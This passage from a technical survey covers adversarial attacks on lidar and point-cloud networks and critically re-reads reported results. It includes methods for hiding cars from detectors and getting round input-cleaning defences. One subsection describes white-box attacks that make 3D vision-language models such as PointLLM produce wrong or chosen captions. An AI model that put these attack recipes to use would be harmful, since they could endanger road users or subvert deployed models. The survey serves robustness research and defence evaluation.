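| Square Attack, L∞ | 0.3 | 19.5% | not tested |

Square Attack changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help, without using gradients. With 1,000 queries it did far more damage than PGD under the same limit, so PGD was not working properly. Gkillas and colleagues ran PGD for 40 steps, each 1/40 of the limit, so a value reaches the edge of the limit only if its gradient has the same sign at every step. They present white-box attacks as an upper bound on the risk, but the white-box figure of 38.3% overstated the network's robustness by almost 19 percentage points, and the true figure may be lower still. They also do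 not give the unit of the limits, so readers cannot convert 0.3 into centimetres.

Under an L2 limit of 6, CENet and FIDNet each lost roughly 17 points, about as much as LENet. All three networks date from 2022 or earlier, and the results do not extend to the transformers that now lead on driving data.

An earlier paper from the same group, *Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation* (2025), found that changes to the range view did nearly twice as much damage as changes to the 3D points. One likely reason is that turning the points into an image rounds each point's direction to the nearest cell, and the gradient does not pass through the rounding. Direct changes to the image avoid this step, but they are less like anything an attacker could do to a scanner.

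The newest attacks drop the distance limit. *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026) steers a diffusion model with the gradient of a segmentation loss as it generates a range image. There is no original scan to compare against, so the usual distances do not apply, and a tester has to establish by other means that the scene is realistic and its labels are correct. *Adversarial Attacks against LiDAR Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* places real objects, such as cardboard and road signs, at chosen spots and reports more than 90% success on the road.

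### Which scores an attack on a detector changes

A detector proposes many overlapping boxes for each object and then keeps the one with the highest confidence. If an attack lowers only that box's confidence, the detector keeps the next most confident box instead. The survey *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) calls a box positive if its overlap with the real object and its confidence both exceed set thresholds. To hide a car, an attack has to push every positive box below at least one of these thresholds.

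Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving*, minimise

Σ IoU(b, b*) · log c,

where b* is the car's true box and the sum runs over all boxes b with an IoU and a confidence c above 0.1. A box with an IoU of 0.8 contributes −0.08 at a confidence of 0.9 and −1.84 at 0.1. The weighting by IoU makes sense, but the logarithm has a drawback. If c comes from the usual sigmoid function, the slope with respect to the raw score is proportional to 1 − c, so the attack pulls only a tenth as hard on a box at 0.99 as on one at 0.9.

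The attack adds points in the space above a car's roof and changes only their distance from the scanner, so each stays on its laser ray. It targets MVX-Net, which combines lidar with camera images, and does not alter the images. In a test on 100 cars from KITTI, a set of real street scans, 20 added points hid 39% of the cars and 200 points hid 99%. Distant cars were easier to hide because fewer lidar points fall on them.

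To make the detector report a car that isn't there, an attacker instead raises its confidence in a box on empty road. Gkillas and colleagues raise the detector's whole training loss, which combines penalties for missed objects, false boxes and misplaced boxes.

### What average precision hides

The standard score for detectors is average precision. To compute it, evaluators rank all predicted boxes by confidence and go down the list, recording what share of the boxes so far are correct (precision) and what share of the real objects they cover (recall). Average precision is the average precision over the levels of recall, and mAP is its average over classes. For cars in KITTI, a box counts as correct if its IoU with the real box is at least 0.7.

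Changing a detector's confidence scores affects average precision only if it changes their order. Suppose a detector finds all five cars in a scene with confidences from 0.9 down to 0.5 and reports nothing else, so its average precision is 100%. If an attack halves every score, average precision is still 100%, but a vehicle that ignores boxes below 0.5 would miss all five cars.

The overlap threshold makes different errors count the same. For a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, moving the box 32 cm sideways brings the IoU below 0.7. The car then counts as missed, as if it had vanished, and the shifted box counts as a false detection. A car 8 m ahead also has the same weight in the score as one at 40 m. Recall at a fixed confidence threshold, broken down by distance and at more than one overlap threshold, would show these differences.

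### Cells and gradients

Most lidar detectors first sort the points into cells, which are voxels in SECOND and vertical columns in PointPillars. This sorting is a rounding operation. If the cells are 16 cm wide, a point at 15.9 cm is in the first cell and a point at 16.1 cm is in the second. The gradient at 15.9 cm describes how the first cell's contents would change if the point stayed in that cell, so it doesn't account for the point changing cells after moving 2 mm. Guesmi and Shafique list average height, intensity and point density as common features. Average height changes smoothly as points move within a cell, but some features, such as density, have no useful gradient because they stay constant until a point crosses a boundary.

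Gkillas and colleagues attacked both detectors on KITTI with full access. The table gives the share of the original mAP that remained.

| Edit | Budget | SECOND | PointPillars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift points | 5 cm per point | 90.9% | 33.0% |
| Shift points | 10 cm per point | 65.5% | 10.6% |
| Remove points | 0.5% of the scan | 83.2% | 80.3% |
| Remove points | 1.5% of the scan | 68.0% | 57.4% |
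| Add 300 points | 0.5 m displacement | 65.3% | 75.8% |
| Add 300 points | 0.7 m displacement | 71.1% | 76.8% |

They suggest that voxel-based detectors are less sensitive to small shifts. An equally good explanation is that the gradient guides the attack less well through SECOND's voxels, in which case a better search would narrow the gap. When the attack added points, SECOND lost more than PointPillars. The last two rows are also suspicious. An attacker with a limit of 0.7 m can do everything that one with 0.5 m can, so the weaker result under the larger limit reflects a weakness in the search, not a property of the detector.

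Gradient-free methods avoid the rounding problem. LiDAttack, a genetic algorithm that Gkillas and colleagues include, lowered SECOND's mAP from 70.4% to 52.5% by placing 20 points near each target, with at most 1,000 queries per target.

### Which parts of a car detectors rely on

*Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack*, by You, Xu and Demetriou, asks where on an object the evidence for a detection lies. They divide the view from the scanner into frustums, wedges one degree wide in the horizontal direction, and rank these by importance:

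1. Move all the points of one object to the nearest corner of a region around it, then return them to their places in 25 steps, with the rest of the scene unchanged.
2. At each step, compute the gradient of the scores for the box that best matches the object, and add up the results for each point. This is the method of integrated gradients.
3. Lay a grid of 64 by 32 cells over the object's box, and sum the values in each cell over thousands of scenes. The result is one map for all cars.
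4. For a new car, rank the frustums by the map values of the points in them, and remove the points in the top ones or shift them along their rays.

The maps put most of the weight on the edges of the car and little or negative weight on its centre. PointPillars relied mainly on one corner, while SECOND relied on an L-shape along two sides.

The attack with 20 frustums hid 96.55% of cars 5 to 8 m ahead on nuScenes, another driving dataset. Simulated versions of two earlier spoofing attacks, which select the central frustums, hid 78.29% and 73.47%. Attacking three frustums hid 97.00% of pedestrians in KITTI, compared with about 74% for the older attacks. Removing points worked about as well as shifting them.

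You and colleagues conclude that detectors concentrate their evidence in a small part of the object, but their budgets can remove whole objects. A car 1.8 m wide, seen squarely from behind at 5 to 8 m, covers only 13 to 20 degrees, so 20 frustums can remove every point on it. At 25 m it covers about 4 degrees, and the paper reports that five frustums hid 94.5% of cars at that distance. Three frustums cover a pedestrian 60 cm wide from about 11 m onwards. No detector could find an object whose points have all been removed, so results with small budgets on near cars are better evidence for the conclusion. On nuScenes, ten guided frustums hid as many cars as 20 central ones, so the choice of frustum clearly matters.

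A map made on PointPillars hid 94.84% of cars from SECOND, more than SECOND's own map did (88.12%). You et al. see this as a sign that the two detectors share weaknesses, but it could also mean that gradients through SECOND's voxels make a worse map. You et al. describe the attacker as black-box, able only to query the detector, but making a map requires gradients, so the description fits only when the map comes from a different detector.

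### ModelNet40 results in scenes

Two findings from ModelNet40 have also been reported for scenes. Random perturbations have much less effect than perturbations of the same size along the gradient, and attacks transfer poorly between architectures. *Explaining 3D Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation Models Through Adversarial Attacks* reports medium to low transfer for both coordinate and colour attacks.

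Perturbation budgets for object classifiers do not transfer to lidar detectors. Deleting about 20% of an object's points halved PointNet's accuracy, while deleting 1.5% of a scan's points reduced SECOND's mAP by a third. Most points in a scan lie on roads and buildings, so a small share of the scan can be a large share of the points on the cars. A 10 cm shift reduced PointPillars' mAP by almost nine-tenths, though it equals 0.04 on a car scaled to the unit ball, which is less than the limits common on ModelNet40.

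The critical-point theory also applies differently to PointPillars, which max-pools within each column instead of over the whole cloud. A point alone in its column supplies every maximum there, so nearly every point on a distant car with few returns is critical. Such a car lacks the redundant points that protect PointNet on dense clouds.

### Language models that read point clouds

Some recent models take a point cloud and answer in text. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of 3D Large Vision-Language Models* (January 2026), Liu and Cheung attacked two of them, PointLLM and GPT4Point, with full access to the weights. Their vision attack pushes the features that the point encoder passes to the language model away from the original features or towards those of another object. Their caption attack makes the correct output text less likely or a chosen text more likely. Both attacks use a smoothing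 method based on HiT-ADV to make the perturbations less visible.

| Model and attack | ModelNet40, untargeted | ModelNet40, targeted | Objaverse, untargeted | Objaverse, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointLLM, vision | 85.4% | 14.1% | 91.4% | 15.5% |
| PointLLM, caption | 82.6% | 12.1% | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| GPT4Point, vision | 92.9% | 17.9% | 93.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT4Point, caption | 91.7% | 17.1% | 78.2% | 20.8% |

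The untargeted figures may be inflated, because any answer other than the true label counts as a success, including mistakes the model would have made without the attack. GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the two models' captions on Objaverse only 46.6 and 48.4 points out of 100 before any attack, and 26.4 and 9.9 after the vision attack.

Liu and Cheung interpret the low targeted rates as resilience, which they attribute to an irregular feature space in the point encoder. As evidence, they report that with no limit on the perturbation, changing the encoder's output directly succeeded in 49% to 85% of cases, but moving the points succeeded in only 16% to 24%. Pintor and colleagues list failure without any limit as a sign of a broken attack, so a stuck optimiser could have produced the same numbers as a robust model. The tests cover only single objects, because many language models for whole scenes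 do not pass gradients from the points to the text.

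## Attacking a network whose weights are unknown

Most of the attacks so far used the target network's own weights. Testers, like outsiders, may lack these because companies often treat their models as trade secrets, as Huang and colleagues point out. The remaining options are to query the target or to craft the perturbation on a substitute network and transfer it. Querying can take thousands of requests, which the owner may notice. Transfer needs no queries, but early attacks mostly failed to transfer.

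### The first transfer results

Xiang and colleagues made adversarial clouds using PointNet and tested them on four other networks. Two of these were also PointNets, one trained with data augmentation and the other from different starting weights. The networks hardly ever gave the clouds the label the attacker wanted, so the researchers counted any wrong label as a success in their table.

| Edit | PointNet++ | DGCNN | PointNet, augmented training | PointNet, other starting weights |
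|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted points | 3.9% | 1.9% | 3.0% | 5.5% |
| Added points, Hausdorff penalty | 8.9% | 6.8% | 4.0% | 7.4% |
| Added points, Chamfer penalty | 3.6% | 7.4% | 5.7% | 7.8% |
| Three clusters | 8.9% | 16.9% | 46.5% | 48.3% |
| Three airplanes | 9.6% | 16.5% | 34.5% | 39.2% |

Shifted and individually added points fooled the other networks in fewer than 10% of cases. A second PointNet with the same layers resisted them almost as well as DGCNN did, so differences in architecture cannot fully explain the low rate. The attack minimizes the change needed to fool one network, so the altered cloud lies just across that network's class boundary, and retraining moves the boundary.

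Clusters transferred much better, but mainly to other PointNets. The clusters start from the target class's critical points, where separately trained PointNets may well respond to similar shapes.

### AdvPC: fooling the network twice

Hamdi, Rojas and colleagues (2019), in *AdvPC*, tried to make the perturbation depend less on one network and more on the data. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses a cloud into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the cloud from it. Because it learns from ordinary objects, it tends to remove changes that ordinary objects do not have. The attack works as follows:

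1. Train the autoencoder G on the ModelNet40 training set and freeze it.
2. Pass the perturbed cloud X′ to the substitute classifier F, and also pass its reconstruction G(X′) to F.
3. Lower (1 − γ) · f(F(X′)) + γ · f(F(G(X′))), where f is a margin loss like that of Xiang and colleagues and γ is 0.25.
4. Cut back any coordinate that exceeds the limit, and repeat for 200 steps.

A perturbation that the autoencoder removes does not improve the second term, so the attack favours changes that survive reconstruction. The table gives untargeted success at a limit of 0.18 per coordinate, with Xiang and colleagues' attack rerun under the same limit.

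| Made on | Tested on | Xiang and colleagues | AdvPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | PointNet++ | 10.4% | 27.6% |
| PointNet | DGCNN | 6.8% | 22.4% |
| PointNet++ | PointNet | 7.6% | 12.0% |
| PointNet++ | DGCNN | 6.0% | 22.8% |
| DGCNN | PointNet | 9.2% | 19.6% |
| DGCNN | PointNet++ | 31.2% | 64.4% |

These rates include clouds that the networks would have misclassified anyway. DGCNN's ordinary error rate was 6.3%, so the 6.8% in the second row shows almost no transfer. AdvPC clearly does better, but its success varies with the substitute. DGCNN was the best substitute tested, and a tester who uses only PointNet will underestimate the risk.

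Averaged over all pairs of networks and limits from 0 to 0.75, transfer was 24.9% for AdvPC, 11.5% for the attack of Xiang and colleagues and 8.9% for that of Tsai and colleagues. The second loss term lowered success on the substitute itself, from 100% to 94.8% on DGCNN.

### CoSA: changing prototypes instead of points

*Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective* (2026) also uses an autoencoder, but its attack, CoSA, never moves points directly. It changes the compressed description of the object and decodes the result:

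1. Encode the clouds of each class as lists of 384 numbers, and group these lists into five clusters. The cluster centres are the class's prototypes, the five columns of a matrix D.
2. For the cloud under attack, find five weights α that make Dα as close as possible to its own code. A penalty pushes unneeded weights to zero. The weights then stay fixed.
3. Replace D with D + UΓ, where U has 384 rows and three columns and Γ has three rows and five columns. All the prototypes can therefore change only along the three directions in U.
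4. Decode (D + UΓ)α into a cloud and cut it back to the limit.
5. Adjust U and Γ for 2,000 steps to fool the substitute, with penalties on Chamfer and Hausdorff distance.

With perturbations limited to 0.18, adversarial clouds that CoSA made using PointNet fooled DGCNN in 55.1% of cases, PCT in 48.8%, and PointMamba, which reads the points as a sequence, in 62.7%. CFG, the strongest earlier attack in the comparison, reached 39.3%, 30.4% and 50.8%. Across all twelve pairs of different networks on ModelNet40, CoSA averaged 51% and CFG 37%. CoSA's transfer rates from PointNet were higher on the real scans of ScanObjectNN, at 64% to 74%.

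The ablation shows which part of the method matters. All of these clouds come from PointNet, with the limit at 0.18:

| Prototypes | Three shared directions | DGCNN | PCT | PointMamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 27.4% | 18.5% | 23.6% |
| no | yes | 32.2% | 23.8% | 25.2% |
| yes | no | 52.3% | 45.9% | 59.4% |
| yes | yes | 55.1% | 48.8% | 62.7% |

Most of the gain comes from the prototypes, and the three directions add only about 3 percentage points. The algebra suggests this is because restricting the attack to three directions excludes nothing if it fits U to each cloud separately, as the printed objective implies. The change to a single cloud's code is the vector UΓα, so an attacker who wants a change v can make v's direction the first column of U and choose Γ to give the right length. The restriction would matter only if many clouds had to share the same U.

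The prototype-based code Dα only approximates the original code, so decoding it gives a somewhat different object before any attack. The ablation omits these rebuilt but unattacked clouds, so it is unclear how many of the errors come from rebuilding alone.

Comparisons with older attacks also need care. Hamdi and colleagues' paper, the CoSA paper and *Topo-ADV* all give the same success rates for AdvPC, 22.4% from PointNet to DGCNN and 19.6% in the other direction. The later papers probably copied these figures, although their victim networks were trained separately. *Topo-ADV* reports 22.9% and 21.2% for its own attack, but such small gaps against copied figures are weak evidence that it transfers better than AdvPC.

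### Eleven attacks on eight networks

Ji and colleagues generated every adversarial cloud in their 2023 benchmark using a PointNet, then tested it on eight separately trained networks, including another PointNet. The attacker makes no queries, so the benchmark measures how well attacks transfer between networks. Attacks that shift points move each coordinate by at most 0.16, the addition attack adds 100 points, and the deletion attack removes 200 of 1,024.

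The first column of figures gives the average success rates that Ji and colleagues report. The other two come from the accuracies they list for the eight undefended networks, which misclassified 10.9% of unaltered clouds on average.

| Attack | Reported average | Errors, undefended networks | Errors beyond those on clean clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 51.8% | 78.1% | 67.2 points |
| Shape-invariant attack | 36.2% | 64.1% | 53.2 |
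| L3A, a 2021 attack designed to avoid poor local optima | 33.9% | 48.0% | 37.1 |
| Deletion by saliency score | 27.2% | 29.3% | 18.4 |
| AOF | 25.4% | 37.1% | 26.2 |
| Tsai and colleagues | 20.6% | 35.3% | 24.4 |
| GeoA³ | 18.8% | 24.1% | 13.2 |
| AdvPC | 15.8% | 20.0% | 9.1 |
| Addition | 14.3% | 20.1% | 9.2 |
| Iterated gradient method | 14.0% | 16.2% | 5.4 |
| Shifts by Xiang and colleagues | 12.5% | 12.2% | 1.3 |

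The reported averages cover 40 combinations of network and defence, and only eight of these are undefended. PGD therefore appears to succeed about half the time, although it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the clouds when the network was undefended. Including defended networks also moves deletion from sixth place to fourth, because filters and reconstruction are less effective against missing points than against misplaced ones.

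Almost all of the 12.5% average success rate at the bottom of the table comes from mistakes the networks also make on clean clouds. Subtracting the clean error gives a fairer figure, but only an approximate one, because an attack can occasionally turn a wrong answer into a right one.

Some entries are unreliable. In the block for hybrid training, a defence that trains on several kinds of attack, four networks have exactly the same accuracies under AdvPC and the attack of Tsai and colleagues as they have in the block for IF-Defense. The hybrid training block probably contains copied values, which would also affect the reported averages.

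High accuracy in this benchmark shows only that a network resists adversarial clouds made on PointNet, not that it is robust. CurveNet kept 79.9% accuracy when the attacker added 100 points this way. In tests by Alonso and colleagues, where the attacker had full access to CurveNet's weights, adding 100 points reduced its accuracy to 0.41%.

The PGD clouds were made on PointNet, yet PointNet kept 34.3% accuracy on them, more than any other victim network, while PointConv kept 9.8%. If PGD exploited weaknesses specific to PointNet, the order should be reversed, as it is for several of the subtler attacks. PGD may instead roughen the whole surface, which would most hurt networks that rely on local neighbourhoods. A control that moved every coordinate by 0.16 in a random direction would help settle this, but the benchmark doesn't include one.

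AdvPC was designed to transfer but ranked eighth in the benchmark. It produced error rates of 26.4% on undefended PointNet++ and 23.1% on undefended DGCNN. Hamdi and colleagues had measured 27.6% and 22.4% with the same kind of substitute network, and published transfer rates rarely agree this closely.

### Small changes or transfer

Ji and colleagues noticed that the attacks with the least visible changes tended to transfer worst. The CoSA paper gives distances for seven attacks made on PointNet. The transfer column shows the average success on DGCNN, PCT and PointMamba at a limit of 0.18.

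| Attack | Chamfer distance | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | 0.00004 | 2.5% |
| Tsai and colleagues | 0.00046 | 6.2% |
| AdvPC | 0.00089 | 22.6% |
| AOF | 0.00166 | 30.5% |
| CoSA | 0.00175 | 55.5% |
| PF-Attack, which splits the perturbation into random parts | 0.00253 | 28.8% |
| CFG | 0.00356 | 40.2% |

Larger perturbations generally transfer better, but CoSA transfers much better than AOF at almost the same Chamfer distance. The comparison slightly favors CoSA, because its L2 distance is 62% larger. Increasing CoSA's distance penalty reduced transfer but barely changed success on PointNet, the substitute, so a tester who measured success only on the substitute would miss the drop in transfer.

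A looser perturbation limit does not give the same benefit by itself. When Hamdi and colleagues raised the limit from 0.18 to 0.45, AdvPC's transfer rate from PointNet to PointNet++ fell from 27.6% to 26.8%. The attack already fooled the substitute at the lower limit, so the optimiser gained little from larger perturbations.

Researchers explain the weak transfer in different ways. Xiang and colleagues suspected that special properties of 3D networks cause it, and Ji and colleagues also blame the networks' distinctive characteristics. This does not easily explain why the second PointNet resisted the attack, since it shared those characteristics with the first. AdvPC and CoSA are based on the idea that ordinary attacks overfit the substitute's weights, which better explains the second PointNet's resistance.

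Other authors stress what the networks have in common. *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance* reports that different architectures rely on the same critical features, which its attack, CFG, targets. Huang and colleagues ranked the points of each cloud by how strongly moving them along the surface affects the classification. On average, two networks shared 75.8% of their top 30% of points, compared with 30% expected by chance. They also report a 40.3% overlap among three networks, but the two figures cannot both be right. If each of two networks shares 75.8% of a third one's top points, all three must have at least 51.6% in common.

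An attack can overfit to one network even when networks share weaknesses, because it may exploit a weakness specific to that network. The clouds that transfer best may also have really changed class. Hamdi and colleagues found that after reconstruction, an altered toilet looked like a chair. Every good classifier should label such a cloud a chair, and so should people. None of these transfer experiments included human labels for the altered clouds, so they don't show whether the networks share a flaw or the objects changed class.

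### Querying the target

In a score-based query attack, the attacker sees the target's confidence for every class, while in a decision-based attack the attacker sees only the final label.

Huang and colleagues present their score-based attack as the first query attack on point cloud recognition. It still uses a substitute, but only to decide where to start:

1. On the substitute, compute the gradient of each point within its tangent plane. Its length ranks the points, and its direction gives the line along which to move each one.
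2. Take the highest-ranked point and move it a fixed step along its line.
3. Query the target, and keep the move if the confidence in the true class falls.
4. Try the opposite direction too, since the target's gradient may have the other sign.
5. Go on to the next point until the label changes or no points are left.

Each point requires at most two queries, so attacking a cloud of 1,024 points takes at most 2,048 queries after the first. A substitute that ranks the points badly slows this attack, but it makes a transfer attack fail.

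Tao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *3DHacker*, dropped the need for scores. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Black-Box Attacks on 3D Point Clouds*, extended the method, which is targeted and starts from a cloud that already has the wrong label:

1. Blend the original with several objects of other classes. The blending mixes graph frequencies, because averaging coordinates would mangle both shapes.
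2. Among the blends that receive the chosen label, pick the one closest to the original. Move it towards the original until the label is about to change back.
3. Make many small random moves from this boundary cloud and query each one. Averaging the moves, with a minus sign for those that lose the chosen label, estimates the direction that leads deeper into the target class.
4. Use that direction to search along a semicircle for a boundary cloud nearer the original, then repeat.

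The attack took an average of 2,405 queries on PointNet, 2,660 on DGCNN and 2,800 on PointNet++, of which only 124 to 156 were used to find the first boundary cloud. Liu and colleagues compare the PointNet figure with 13,392 for a competing attack. These averages are hard to reconcile with the stated settings of 100 rounds and 30√t random moves in round t, which would take about 20,000 queries for the third step alone. The attack must therefore usually stop after roughly 23 rounds or use fewer moves.

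On PointNet, the size of the change depended on the number of queries. The last column converts the squared Hausdorff distance to the scale of the car from the earlier examples.

| Queries | Success | Squared Hausdorff distance | On the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 82.4% | 0.0354 | 48 cm |
| 1,000 | 94.2% | 0.0216 | 37 cm |
| 2,000 | 100% | 0.0148 | 31 cm |
| 2,405 | 100% | 0.0123 | 28 cm |
| 4,000 | 100% | 0.0105 | 26 cm |

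The distances matter more than the success rates, because an attack of this kind has a wrongly labelled cloud from its second step onwards and uses later queries only to shrink the change. In the same paper, the white-box attack of Xiang and colleagues reached a squared Hausdorff distance of 0.0105 and an L2 size of 0.55, while the label-only attack reached an L2 size of 0.81 with 2,405 queries. Seeing only the label therefore made the change about 50% larger in L2, a modest loss compared with those in most transfer attacks.

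Liu and colleagues have two targets in mind, online services that process 3D models and the perception systems of self-driving cars. The attack suits online services because a customer can upload any cloud, although a service may limit the number of requests. Cars have no such interface. An attacker who can only place objects in front of a car's scanner would need a new scan for every query and would have to reshape the object to within centimetres each time. Even at ten scans a second, 2,405 queries would take four minutes. Someone who owns the same model of car could run the queries on its software instead, but might then be able to extract the weights as well.

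## Testing a defence with attacks designed against it

A gradient-based attack targets a particular system. If the attacker computes gradients for PointNet alone, but the deployed system first deletes suspicious points, the attack can fail even though the system is easy to fool. An adaptive attack avoids this problem by targeting the whole system, including the defence. Most published defences of point-cloud classifiers clean the input, but most of their test results come from attacks designed against the classifier alone.

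### Four ways to clean a cloud

Random subsampling keeps each point in the cloud with some probability, which is one half in the formula given in *DUP-Net* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2018). If an attack depends on ten particular points, all ten then survive with probability 1/1,024. But the classifier also loses about half of the unperturbed points, and against a targeted attack on PointNet, accuracy never rose above 65.1%, whatever share of the points Zhou and colleagues removed.

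Statistical outlier removal chooses which points to delete. For each point xᵢ it computes the average distance to the k nearest neighbours,

dᵢ = (1/k) Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖,

then the mean d̄ and the standard deviation σ of these values over the whole cloud. It keeps xᵢ only if dᵢ < d̄ + α·σ. The usual settings are k = 2 and α = 1.1. Because the threshold is relative, the filter also trims clean clouds. If the distances followed a bell curve, it would delete about 14% of the points.

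An attacker can also move a relative threshold. Suppose a cloud has 1,000 surface points with dᵢ = 0.07 and ten lifted points with dᵢ = 0.15. A threshold set at the mean plus 1.1 standard deviations is 0.0708 + 1.1 × 0.0079 = 0.0795, so the filter removes all ten lifted points. If the attacker adds ten decoys far from the object, with dᵢ = 0.9, the threshold rises to 0.169, and the filter removes the decoys but keeps the lifted points.

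DUP-Net removes outliers and then passes the remaining points through PU-Net, a network that upsamples them into a denser, more even cloud of 2,048 points on the same surface. Zhou and colleagues reason that an attack pushes a cloud away from the family of natural shapes and that upsampling brings it back. They report that the best version of the defence eliminated 83.8% of shifting attacks on PointNet, 50.0% of addition attacks with a Hausdorff penalty, and 9.0% of attacks that deleted 200 points. Upsampling fills gaps between the remaining points, but it does not restore a missing part such as a lamp's base.

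IF-Defense goes further than the other defences by reconstructing the surface. It fits an implicit function, a network that describes a surface by giving a value, such as inside or outside, for any position in space. It then moves the points to match that surface. According to *APC*, this takes 3.2 seconds per cloud, compared with 0.3 for DUP-Net. The accuracies below are also from *APC*, and the last column is the average over eleven attacks on PointNet with ModelNet40.

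| Defence | PointNet, clean ModelNet40 | DGCNN, clean ModelNet40 | PointNet, clean ScanObjectNN | PointNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6% | 90.1% | 80.4% | 6.0% |
| Random subsampling | 86.1% | 79.3% | 78.3% | 55.7% |
| Outlier removal | 86.3% | 87.5% | 79.7% | 65.8% |
| DUP-Net | 85.5% | 54.2% | 79.1% | 72.3% |
| IF-Defense | 84.8% | 86.9% | 43.3% | 80.6% |

The two elaborate defences can each greatly reduce accuracy on clean data. DUP-Net lowers DGCNN's accuracy by 36 percentage points, probably because the upsampled cloud has different neighbourhoods from those DGCNN learned. IF-Defense nearly halves PointNet's accuracy on real scans, which have missing sides and so don't fit its model of complete shapes.

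### Getting a gradient through DUP-Net

Zhou and colleagues count it as an advantage that outlier removal is not differentiable, since an attacker with full access then has no gradient to follow. Sun and colleagues showed in 2020 that this protection is thin. For a point that the filter keeps, the output coordinates are the input coordinates, so the derivative is simply 1. For a deleted point it is 0. The derivative is missing only at the moment when a point crosses the threshold. The filter is therefore a mask, and the attack works as follows:

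1. Run the filter on the current cloud and record which points it keeps.
2. Pass those points through the upsampler and the classifier, both of which are differentiable, and compute the gradient of the loss.
3. Move the kept points along the gradient. The deleted ones have none.
4. Run the filter again, since the move may have changed the list of survivors, and repeat.

The filter removes any point that strays too far, and a removed point no longer contributes to the attack, so the search favours changes that survive the filter. The printed formula multiplies deleted points by zero, which would move them to the origin instead of removing them, so this detail is worth checking when reimplementing the attack.

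Sun and colleagues used the official DUP-Net code with a PointNet trained on ModelNet40. They used the Carlini-Wagner method for a targeted L2 attack on three parts of the system.

| Target of the attack | Accuracy of PointNet | With upsampler | With filter and upsampler | Mean L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.3% | 87.5% | 86.3% | 0 |
| PointNet only | 0.0% | 23.9% | 84.5% | 0.77 |
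| Upsampler and PointNet | 2.3% | 0.0% | 74.7% | 0.71 |
| Filter, upsampler and PointNet | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.62 |

The 84.5% comes from the test in the original DUP-Net paper. Including the defence in the attack reduced this figure to 0.0%. The upsampler by itself left 23.9%, so most of the apparent protection had come from the filter.

To do this, the attacker needed a change about twice as large, 1.62 compared with 0.77. Spread evenly over 1,024 points, a change of 1.62 moves each point by 0.05. For the car scaled to fit the unit ball, that is 13 cm at its original size, compared with 6 cm for the smaller change. Sun and colleagues call the adversarial clouds almost indistinguishable to people, based on pictures.

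Even the doubled distance may overstate the defence's strength. In the same table, untargeted PGD with 200 steps and a limit of 0.01 per coordinate reduced DUP-Net's accuracy to 5.4%. Over 3,072 coordinates, that limit allows an L2 distance of at most 0.55, less than the 0.77 of the attack that ignored the defence. Untargeted attacks are easier, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But changes this small create no outliers to remove, and Sun and colleagues found the upsampler sensitive to this kind of perturbation.

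### GvG-PointNet++

Dong and colleagues built their 2020 defence into the network instead of preprocessing the input. GvG-PointNet++ computes features for local groups of points and predicts a vector from each group to the centre of the whole object. If the predicted centre lies more than 0.08 from the true one, the network discards that group's features as suspect. Training adds a penalty, the gather loss, for vectors that miss the centre.

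The original evaluation used only attacks on the ordinary classification loss. A discarded group passes back no gradient, so the mask kept blocking the attack. Sun and colleagues tried two other losses. One raises the classification loss while keeping the gather loss low, so that the altered groups stay in use, and a ten-step search sets the balance between the two. The other leaves out classification and only makes the vectors miss their target, until the network has discarded too many of its own features to classify anything. The table gives the remaining accuracy.

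| Loss attacked | L2 limit 0.08 | L2 limit 0.16 | L2 limit 0.32 | Coordinate limit 0.01 | Coordinate limit 0.05 | Coordinate limit 0.075 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 25.2% | 16.9% | 15.4% | 30.6% | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Both together | 7.5% | 4.4% | 2.1% | 20.1% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Gather loss only | 8.5% | 4.1% | 2.7% | 17.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The abstract's claim of 100% attack success holds for GvG-PointNet++ only under the larger coordinate limits. Under the L2 limits, the attack failed on a few clouds. The third row still shows a problem for any defence that rejects suspicious features, because an attacker can succeed by triggering the rejection.

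After these results, Sun and colleagues turned to adversarial training, where the choice of pooling affected the outcome, as described earlier. Later researchers still proposed defences that clean the input.

### Defences from 2025 and 2026

*3D-ANC* changes the last layer of the network. An ordinary classifier learns one direction in feature space for each class, and the directions of similar classes can end up close together. 3D-ANC sets the same angle between every pair of directions, about 91.5 degrees for 40 classes. Training can rotate all the directions together but can't change the angles between them. A second loss pulls each cloud's features towards the mean of its own class and away from the nearest other class. At inference, the defence removes outliers first.

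With the 3D-ANC defence, accuracy on ModelNet40 averaged 78.8% for PointNet, 80.9% for DGCNN and 77.3% for PCT over five attacks, but fell to between 54.8% and 63.6% over four attacks that try to preserve the shape. None of the nine attacks was designed against 3D-ANC, and "adaptive" in the paper's title refers to the training. An attack designed against it could push the features directly towards another class's known direction and treat the filter as a mask.

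The test settings raise a further doubt. The shifting attack used a fixed weight of 0.5 to balance distance against misclassification, whereas Xiang and colleagues search for a suitable weight for each cloud. 3D-ANC caps the length of its features and class directions, which also caps the scores. The same fixed weight can then penalise moving points much more heavily, relative to misclassification, than it does in an ordinary network, and the attack would stall for a reason unrelated to robustness.

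*PWAVEP* needs no training and leaves the classifier unchanged. It links each point to its 20 nearest neighbours and applies a wavelet transform, which measures how the coordinates vary around each point at several scales. It then scores each point by combining the classifier's gradient with how unusual the point's spacing is. It deletes the 1% of points with the highest scores. For the next 9%, it sets the most suspicious band of wavelet coefficients to zero and rebuilds the coordinates.

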